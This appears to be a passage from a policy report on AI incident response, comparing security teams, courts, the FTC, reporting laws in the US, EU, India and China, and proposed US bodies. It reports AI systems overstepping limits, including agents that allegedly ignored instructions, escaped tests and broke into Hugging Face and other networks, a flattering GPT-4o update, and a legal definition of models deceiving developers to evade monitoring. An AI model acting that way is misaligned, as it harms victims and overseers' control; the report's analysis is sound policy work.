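Security teams can reasonably reply that they already help with outages, employees' mistakes and industrial accidents, none of which requires an attacker. They also know how to rank problems, keep logs and review what happened afterward, and a company would waste those skills if it refused to use them for AI harms.

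The GPT-4o update is the best evidence for this reply. OpenAI watched early signals, made a quick temporary change, restored the previous version and published a detailed review within a week. Willison (2025) compared the review to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The comparison holds because an engineer with no expertise in AI flattery could have managed the rollback.

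Deciding that the rollback was necessary took different skills. ChatGPT was online, its data was safe and the trial users had been happy. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on "direct harms performed by a malicious user", though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. A security team brought in to supervise the launch might well have overlooked flattery too.

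Logging seems to have worked in the Raine case, if the parents' figures are accurate. Triage is harder because of the scale. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For the 500 million users it had that April, that would be 750,000 people a week. A ten-minute human review for each person would require more than 3,000 full-time staff.

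Security teams can address this by grouping alerts by account, so that many warnings about one user stand out from scattered warnings about thousands. An account with 23 flags above 90% confidence would probably rank near the top. But the person who opened that alert would need training in suicide prevention, clear authority to act and someone to contact, none of which a security analyst with an incident playbook has by default.

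The reply is weakest in the speech recognition case. No single transcript would trigger an alert, because the systems made many mistakes for everyone. Ordinary logs probably wouldn't reveal the pattern either, since they don't usually record a speaker's race. To find it, the researchers had to assemble nearly 20 hours of recordings from five cities and match the speakers by age and gender. A security-style review can't replace that study, but it can help afterward by recording the cause, assigning the repair and setting a date for a new test.

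### Who handles these harms in practice

Product teams act fastest because they control the model. OpenAI's staff changed ChatGPT's instructions within about three days of the start of the release, and no outside body could have done that. But product teams are not independent. The company that wanted the launch also judged the testers' doubts and decided how much to tell the public. OpenAI admitted afterward that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block future launches, even when the evidence is only a tester's impression. That change is sensible, but the company would still be judging its own models.

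Courts are more independent and can award damages. In an earlier case against Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Lawsuits can also change products. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of Facebook's face recognition, which Meta ended in late 2021 after a $650 million settlement of an Illinois privacy case.

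Lawsuits, however, are slow and require someone with a claim. The Raines sued four months after their son died, and OpenAI filed its defense three months after that. A family also has to argue about what caused one particular death, which a failure rate across millions of conversations can't determine. Speakers who receive slightly worse transcripts may each lose too little to justify a lawsuit, or never find out about the gap. A settlement can compensate a family without establishing what went wrong for anyone else.

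The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

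On October 26, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

These powers could uncover facts that a victim would struggle to obtain, such as what a company knew about a chatbot's failures while it advertised the product as safe. State attorneys general are already pursuing that kind of case. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of them sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

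The FTC is limited mainly by having to show an unfair or deceptive practice, because an AI system can do harm without one. The flattering update might qualify if OpenAI had promised something the model plainly didn't deliver, but a mistake the company corrected in a few days would make a weak case. A speech recognizer's accuracy gap could be hard to challenge as deception if the seller never promised equal accuracy. In July 2026, the commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about one kind of AI bias, but PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the subject as political bias.

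The inquiry is also too slow to be a good substitute for incident response. It began in the summer, and the FTC was still collecting documents and testimony in late October. Newer laws that require companies to report serious harm may get officials involved sooner. For now, a parent who finds a dangerous conversation depends on the company to change the chatbot's behavior right away.

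## Meeting legal reporting duties that point to different authorities

A growing number of laws require companies to report an AI incident to officials within days or even hours, long before a court or the FTC would learn of it. The laws name different recipients, so one event can require separate reports to a cybersecurity team, an AI regulator and a state emergency office, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident.

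Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. This fairly describes much US practice, since reports to CISA and notices under the October 2026 practices are voluntary, but it fits the European Union, India and China less well.

### Who must report, and how fast

The table shows the main duties as of early December 2026. The first five rows are cybersecurity laws, and the rest are AI laws.

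| Law | Who reports what | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organizations, substantial cyber incidents | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Awaiting final rule |
| NIS2 (EU) | Companies in essential and important sectors, significant incidents | National CSIRT or competent authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | In force through national laws |
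| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of digital products, exploited flaws and severe incidents | National CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, then a final report | Since September 11, 2026 |
| CERT-In directions (India) | Companies, service providers and public bodies, listed incidents | CERT-In, the national response team | 6 hours | Since 2022 |
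| Incident reporting measures (China) | Network operators, all but the least serious incidents | Provincial cyberspace office; sector authority and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Since November 1, 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers, critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
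| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, serious incidents | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems, serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Probably from December 2, 2027, in practice |

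Illinois's SB 315 resembles the New York law and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers should check the enacted text for the reporting deadline and the authority that receives reports, because California and New York already differ on both.

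### What the cybersecurity laws cover

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but companies do not have to report incidents under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. Mascellino reports that the rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10. CISA does not appear to have published it since. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

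A security executive quoted in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) estimates that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors. Under the 2024 draft, they would have to keep logs, messages and other evidence for two years, and CISA could subpoena those that failed to report. Reports would be exempt from public records requests, and the government couldn't use them as evidence in enforcement actions. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

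CIRCIA will probably bring in few reports from AI developers about their own agents. The duty to report falls on the organization that suffers the incident, so a developer would not have to report solely because its agent broke into a hospital. Congress also excluded events that threatened a system without jeopardizing it, which leaves out most near-misses.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, has a broader definition. It covers any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that people reach through network and information systems. The definition does not include the words "without lawful authority", so an outage caused by a software bug counts. To be reportable, the incident must also be significant, meaning it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people.

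A company's 24-hour warning under NIS2 must indicate whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act. That is hard to judge if the intruder is an AI agent of unknown origin. "Suspected" is probably the right answer on the first day, and the company can correct it in the 72-hour notification.

The Cyber Resilience Act raises the same problem more sharply. A software maker must report a flaw when it has reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. If an AI agent exploited the flaw without instructions from anyone, the maker could argue that there was no malicious actor. It would be wiser to report anyway, because the next intruder to find the flaw may well be a criminal.

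India's CERT-In directions list about 20 types of incident, including attacks and suspicious activity that affect AI and machine learning systems. CERT-In would therefore expect a report of a poisoned model within six hours. If an AI agent broke into an Indian company, the company could report the break-in as ordinary unauthorized access. But a chatbot that recommended a dangerous drug dose would not fit the AI entry unless someone had interfered with the chatbot.

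China's measures cover harm to networks, data or applications from software or hardware defects and failures, even without an attacker, provided that the harm affects the state, society or the economy. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services that deals with harmful content as well as attacks. The guide is not a law, but AI companies can use it to classify an event before they decide whether the measures apply.

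### What the AI laws cover

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A capable model trained with less falls outside the duty, whatever it does. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
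- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's definition closely follows California's. Both exclude many control incidents, because an agent can take many unauthorized actions without injuring anyone. The Hugging Face break-in apparently hurt nobody, so it would have been reportable only if it met the last description. OpenAI's agents certainly evaded the company's limits, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI and whether their behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

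The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company can therefore have to report an incident even if there was no attack and the system did exactly what its user asked.

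The Act has separate duties for models and systems. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, who must report to the national authorities that check products on the market. If a high-risk system is itself a medical device, its provider reports injuries under the existing medical device rules instead.

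Much of the Act took effect on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not clearly extend to Article 73, but its reporting duty has little effect until the rules that identify high-risk systems apply, so December 2027 is the more realistic starting date.

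### How the EU duty worked in 2026

In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). On September 7, a spokesperson for the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI.

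OpenAI may not have been required to file its serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and the website involved was a dormant wiki. The Commission has not said which article the report came under. Hennis works for a training company rather than a regulator, but his reading of the definition of a serious incident is persuasive on the published facts.

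He suggests that OpenAI had reasons to report even if the law did not require it. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more.

OpenAI made a different choice about a security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. Euractiv also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. The two cases suggest that developers still have a lot of discretion over what they report in Europe too.

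The Commission can now fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, which it could not do a year ago. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other companies, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the rules' first enforcement test. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response.

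*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in these cases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One likely problem is Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This could matter a great deal for agents that escape from a test, especially if they run on an unreleased research model, as most of those at Hugging Face did.

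Hennis found no mention of near-misses in the Act. The Code directs signatories to take near-misses into account when they reassess risks and update their safety documents, but it requires reports only for serious incidents.

### A break-in that delays surgery

A hypothetical case set in March 2027 shows how the duties combine. It assumes that the laws in the table have not changed.

A California developer runs an agent on a long research task, using a model already sold in Europe. Nobody tells the agent to attack anything. On Monday, March 1, it exploits a flaw in remote-access software and enters the network of a Belgian company that makes surgical implants. It changes files, and the company's ordering system stops working. Hospitals postpone 30 operations, and one patient becomes seriously ill while waiting.

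The supplier notices the intrusion at 9:00 on Monday but does not know who is behind it. At 15:00 on Wednesday, the developer traces the activity to its own agent, calls the supplier and hears about the patient. The supplier is large enough for NIS2 to apply, and the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

| Deadline | Who reports | Recipient | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 9:00 | Supplier | Belgium's national CSIRT | NIS2 early warning |
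| Thursday, March 4, 9:00 | Supplier | The same CSIRT | NIS2 notification |
| Thursday, March 4, 15:00 | Developer | A suitable public safety authority | SB 53, if anyone is still in imminent danger |
| Saturday, March 6, 15:00 | Developer | New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
| Monday, March 8, 15:00 | Developer | EU AI Office | AI Act and Code of Practice |
| Thursday, March 18 | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |
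| Early April | Supplier | Belgium's national CSIRT | NIS2 final report |

If the agent exposed personal data, the supplier also has until Thursday morning to tell the data protection authority, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The maker of the remote-access software has its own 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act, unless it argues that no malicious actor was involved. CIRCIA doesn't apply, because the victim is not part of US critical infrastructure.

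Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days. The March 8 deadline comes from the Code, which gives signatories five days to report after they learn that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. The implant company can restore its ordering system, so the two-day limit probably doesn't apply.

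The recipients need different facts. The Belgian CSIRT wants to know how badly the attack has affected the supplier's services, whether other countries are at risk, and which indicators of compromise other companies can search for. The AI Office wants the model's name, the chain of events, the harm, the likely root cause and the developer's planned corrections. California asks only for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

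Neither company can answer all of these questions alone. The supplier knows about the postponed operations but not about the model, while the developer has the model's logs but can't see what happened in the hospital. This affects the deadlines as well as the quality of the reports. SB 53's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and without an injury this break-in probably wouldn't be one. If the developer never asks what happened to patients, that period might never start. Asking the victim about injuries should therefore be part of the first call.

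The developer could also argue that its agent did not cause the illness, because the hospital chose which operations to postpone. That argument is stronger under California's law, which requires a loss of control "causing" the injury, than under the AI Act, which also covers indirect harm.

For about two days, the CSIRT knows about the intrusion and the developer has the agent's records, but nobody has connected the two. The AI Office may not hear about the case until a week after the break-in. The companies can help by exchanging report numbers and including them in every later filing. The developer should also give the AI Office the supplier's name and the network addresses the agent used, even if the office's form has no field for them.

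### The same illness without a break-in

Suppose instead that the supplier had bought the agent to schedule deliveries. The agent is allowed to use the ordering system, and every computer works normally. But the agent puts an urgent order at the back of the queue, and the same patient becomes seriously ill.

| Duty | After the break-in | After the scheduling mistake |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Yes | Probably not |
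| Cyber Resilience Act | Disputed | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Probably, because of the injury | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Yes, if the model's mistake led to the illness |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Only for a high-risk system, and probably not before December 2027 |

The security duties mostly do not apply because the supplier's data and services are intact. If the agent's mistakes had stopped all deliveries, the supplier could reasonably treat the event as a loss of availability under NIS2. A single late order is unlikely to qualify.

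The state laws also do not apply, but for a different reason. The developer did not lose control of the model, which was doing the job the supplier had given it, though doing it badly. One patient's illness is also far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. On this reading, the developer would not have to report even a death to California or New York.

The remaining duty is the developer's, under Article 55. The Code's 15-day deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. But nothing in its own logs would look wrong, so someone else would have to tell it. The hospital may not know that an AI agent scheduled the delivery, and the supplier has no clear duty to report the mistake to anyone. A contract that requires customers to tell the developer about injuries would help more than another deadline.

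Scheduling implant deliveries is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, so Article 73 may never apply. A system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first would be different, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

### Cybersecurity authority or product regulator

India's arrangement is the simplest for a company in an emergency. Companies must report attacks on AI systems to the same response team as every other intrusion, so the incident lead has to contact only one team. However, the duty does not help people harmed by an AI system in ordinary use.

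China also uses cybersecurity channels but covers more events, partly because the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and generative AI services as well as network security. The same authority can therefore handle both intrusions and chatbot output. This broad remit also means that "harmful" can include speech the government forbids. Another country could copy China's deadlines and still cover fewer events, because its response team may have no power over what a chatbot says.

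In the EU, CSIRTs handle reports of intrusions, the AI Office handles reports about the most capable models, and product regulators will handle reports about high-risk systems. This division makes staff at each office more likely to understand the reports they receive, but companies have to work out which office to tell, and some events fall under all three offices.

California sends reports to an emergency services office and New York sends them to a financial regulator, rather than to a cybersecurity agency or a product regulator. An emergency services office is better suited to a disaster that needs ambulances than to an early sign that a model is deceiving its developer. New York's financial regulator already supervises companies' cybersecurity and takes their incident reports, which makes it a less odd choice than it first seems.

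### Would one portal help?

Most US efforts to reconcile these duties aim to let one report satisfy several requirements. CIRCIA created a council, chaired by the Department of Homeland Security, to reduce overlap among federal rules on cyber incidents. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead of its own if the state finds the federal standard at least as strict. A future federal law on AI incidents could therefore replace the report to California, but the council's work on cyber incidents would leave that duty in place.

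The EU has a more ambitious plan for a single entry point for incident reports, which ENISA would run. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". A company would submit one report, and the portal would pass it to every authority entitled to it.

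Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the portal would forward companies' notifications to the right CSIRT or authority, but the existing NIS2 triggers and deadlines would still apply.

The plan did not include AI Act reports. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the affected laws as NIS2, the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the rules on financial firms, critical entities and digital identity. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* also says AI incident reporting is not yet included. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (February 2026), the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to add it.

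Money is probably not the main obstacle to the portal. The Commission estimated that it would cost ENISA €6 million to develop and another €500,000 for each additional law, according to slides for national officials in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The Commission expected ENISA to need 18 months, or up to 24 if the portal failed its checks.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the design in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). According to comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), they argued that a shared portal would leave the differences between the laws in place, and that the EU should instead harmonize the rules and give companies an information page. They have a point, because although a portal would save typing, the implant supplier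 would still have to work out whether its incident is "significant" under one law and "severe" under another.

A May 2026 draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) largely follows that approach. ENISA's site would help a company identify its duties and direct the company to a national entry point, but could not accept reports itself. The Commission would also have six months to outline common definitions, thresholds and deadlines for several laws, which again do not include the AI Act.

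The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the national entry points and rejects an EU-level portal, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and the two must negotiate once it does, so the design could still change.

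Under the current proposals, AI Act reports would not pass through either kind of portal. Adding Article 73 reports to national entry points looks fairly easy, because they already go to national authorities. Article 55 reports go to the AI Office, an EU body, so a national entry point would have to forward them. Under the May draft, an entry point takes reports only under laws that provide for it, so lawmakers would probably have to amend the AI Act as well.

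In the Belgian case, a national entry point would let the supplier combine its reports to the CSIRT and the data protection authority. The developer would still report separately to the AI Office, California and New York. Somebody would still have to notice that both companies were reporting on the same agent.

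## Choosing between existing response bodies and new ones for AI

If a US hospital reported an intruder in its network and an AI developer reported a runaway agent, it is unclear which government office would notice that both reports described the same event. Proposals to fill this gap range from expanding CISA's duties to creating a board that could subpoena witnesses. Most focus on attacks. Only one, a Senate bill for a joint intake desk, clearly covers a chatbot that endangers a patient when no one has tampered with it.

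### Giving CISA more to do

CISA said in 2024 that it was using the JCDC to plan its response to AI incidents, which gives it a head start over a new body. That year, members of Congress proposed the *CISA Securing AI Task Force Act*, which would have created an AI task force that reported to Congress every six months.

In May 2026, former CISA director Jen Easterly called for the agency to take a larger role, working with AI labs, cloud providers and infrastructure operators to find and fix the most serious vulnerabilities before adversaries exploit them (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed a $100 million CISA pilot program that would give operators of critical infrastructure free access to the most capable AI models (Starks, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, 2026). The program could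 help a water company find vulnerabilities in its software, but it wouldn't fund staff to read incident reports.

CISA may struggle to take on more work. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that the agency would normally help policymakers understand how threats are changing but lacked "the bench strength" to do so. In February, CISA was working with the Department of Homeland Security to replace staff it had lost, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

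Hiring could solve that problem, but it would not widen CISA's scope. The agency's playbook leaves risks to life and health to companies' own procedures, and neither Easterly's plan nor Gottheimer's would change that. Congress could broaden CISA's responsibilities, but Senator Rand Paul's complaints about the agency and content moderation suggest that some members would object if it started judging chatbots' answers.

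### The AI-ISAC since July 2025

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI, or AI-ISAC, to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI center and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to create it.

According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters on February 3, 2026, that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through the government. He said officials were considering several options but gave no timeline. They were still working out how to balance government and industry leadership, and they didn't want to duplicate what private groups already do.

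Andersen also hoped to design the center well enough that companies wouldn't later feel they needed "a separate, parallel group". The government does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan. The industry group planning a Shared AI Findings Exchange may therefore end up creating one.

The center probably wouldn't accept reports of harm without an attack. The plan itself refers to security threats, and Cybersecurity Dive's examples are sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. However, Nextgov/FCW describes a channel for threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and "incident reports tied to AI systems", which could in principle include a wrong dose.

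### IT-ISAC's case against a new center

IT-ISAC, the existing center for information technology companies, thinks the government should use existing ISACs. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use. Phishing and customized malware don't have separate ISACs, because companies need someone to assess and rank all the threats they face. IT-ISAC says it already has forums for AI threats, and that nothing stops the government from sharing what it knows through existing channels today.

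This argument is strong for criminals who use AI. If a thief uses a chatbot to write a phishing email, a bank needs much the same warning as for any other phishing email. But IT-ISAC has a stake in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and government attention.

The argument for using existing response bodies is weaker when the AI system itself fails. The AI-ISAC would be the first information sharing and analysis center for a technology instead of an industry, which Cybersecurity Dive attributes to the government's view that AI security affects every sector. The same model might run in a bank, a hospital and a warehouse. If hidden instructions can hijack it, each industry's center might see only one strange case, while a center for AI developers could see all three and contact the company that trained the model.

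AI developers could get some of that benefit by forming a group inside IT-ISAC, which already runs special interest groups. That would be quicker than waiting for the memo. It would work only if the large developers joined and were willing to tell competitors about their models' failures.

An existing ISAC could also share warnings about harm that no attacker caused, if its members wanted to. Hospitals could use their sector's center to warn each other that a chatbot sometimes tells nurses to give methotrexate every day. However, the 2015 sharing law probably wouldn't protect them, and a members-only warning wouldn't reach a small clinic outside the center that used the same chatbot.

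### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI, with CISA responsible for handling cyberthreats to the sector. The new sector would include frontier models, their weights, the systems for evaluating and aligning them, data centers and chips, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026).

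Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that many services now depend on a handful of models, so a single attack could spread across several sectors. Maksimov prefers CISA because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross between them.

Designation as critical infrastructure would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response services, security software and real-time threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that frontier models would probably count as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within an existing sector such as IT. But he expected agencies to fight over which of them would lead on AI security.

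The proposal is mainly about protecting AI companies from attackers. Better data center security would not help a patient who received the wrong dose from a chatbot running there.

CIRCIA's reporting rule could still produce some useful reports. If it had been in force and had covered OpenAI, the company might have had to report, as the victim, that its own agents had taken over one of its servers in early July. The final rule may cover some AI developers anyway, as part of the IT sector.

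### One desk for safety and security reports

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the broadest proposal, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026). Under the bill, NIST would work with CISA to accept voluntary reports of both AI security incidents and AI safety incidents. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" that an AI system's operation will endanger human life, health, property or the environment. CISA's playbook excludes risks to the same four things in almost the same words.

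The process would have several steps:

1. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could report a confirmed or suspected incident.
2. NIST would link reports about the same event under a single identifier and record whether it was a safety or a security incident.
3. It would identify causal factors, including the system itself, how somebody deployed it, and how people operated or misused it.
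4. It would decide whether the event belonged in a public database, giving priority to severe cases, safety-critical systems and widely used products.

The single identifier could be the most useful part. If an agent broke into a hospital, NIST could link the hospital's account of the intruder to the developer's account of the agent. If two hospitals reported the same dangerous answer, NIST could recognize that both were using the same model. But reporting is voluntary, so NIST would have nothing to match if either organization didn't report the incident.

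The definition fits some harms better than others. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users was clearly an event that increased a risk. A chatbot that has given the wrong methotrexate dose in about 4% of answers since launch is harder to classify, because discovering the error doesn't make it more likely. NIST would have 180 days to publish examples of what "materially increases" means, which should include this case. Speech recognition that works badly for Black speakers would mostly fall outside the definition, unless a bad transcript put someone's health or property at risk.

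The list of reporters may also leave out individuals. A hospital could file a report, but a nurse or a grieving parent might need a civil society group to file one for them. NIST could also add cases from public reports, such as news of a lawsuit.

Reports would be exempt from public records requests, and filing one would not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. NIST would also have to anonymize affected parties unless they agreed to be named. But the section that creates the database offers no protection from lawsuits and doesn't stop regulators from using a report. The 2015 law gives more protection to organizations, such as banks, that share the details of a cyberattack.

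**Influence of developers.** The bill would require NIST to consult the developer or provider before publishing information about a safety incident, but not a security incident. Consultation could catch mistakes and would not let the company block publication, but it could delay a warning while the company disputed the cause.

NIST would have a year to set all this up, and the database section provides no money. Another part of the bill would direct NIST to plan a reform of its existing vulnerability database because AI is finding many more software flaws. The agency could therefore be setting up a new database while reforming the existing one.

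A new body could build on existing work. The bill directs NIST to use standard reporting formats as far as possible, and FLARE-AI already offers one. But nobody yet has both the authority to pass on a report that isn't about a security flaw and the expertise to know who should get it.

### The White House task force without CISA

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a White House AI task force meant to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which already works with many of those organizations, was absent.

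The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science and technology advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

Experts told Geller that, without CISA, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. In the administration's defense, the task force is advisory, so its members don't need to run an incident desk. CISA also helped write the guidance on control incidents that came out the day after the first meeting, so the White House hasn't excluded it from AI work entirely.

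The objection is still persuasive because one of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). CISA receives many of those reports and is writing the main reporting rule. A subcommittee that planned a new system without CISA could easily ask companies for the same facts twice.

On November 12, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair from the Defense Department, described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. EconoTimes notes that the discussions produced no rule or new legal protection.

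The standards for developers could matter more to people harmed by a chatbot, but that depends largely on how officials define "safety incident". If they adopted California's definition, a single patient's illness after a bad answer wouldn't count. Warner's definition would cover many more cases.

Five days later, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, to launch a national effort against AI-enabled cyberthreats. They had already pressed the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing in October, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Their new letter also mentioned that several US banks say they can't tell whether an AI agent in a customer's account is rogue or working for the customer, according to Greig and Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers call on White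 House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*. Such a bank doesn't know whether it has seen an attack, so a channel for "AI-powered attacks" is a poor fit for its report.

### Who should investigate an AI company

Johnson reports that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. These critics ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity or incident response firms.

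OpenAI had an incident response firm, CrowdStrike, check key findings in its investigation of the break-in. There is also good reason to involve researchers who study model behavior. An incident response firm can work out which servers an intruder reached and which passwords it took, but may have little experience determining why a model pursued a goal that nobody gave it.

The critics have a stronger point about control. Johnson wrote in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (September 2026) that the companies set the scope, terms and time frames of this outside work. METR and Redwood's review of the July break-in covered only a week because that was what OpenAI requested. A larger firm might not have done better, since a paying client can limit its work too.

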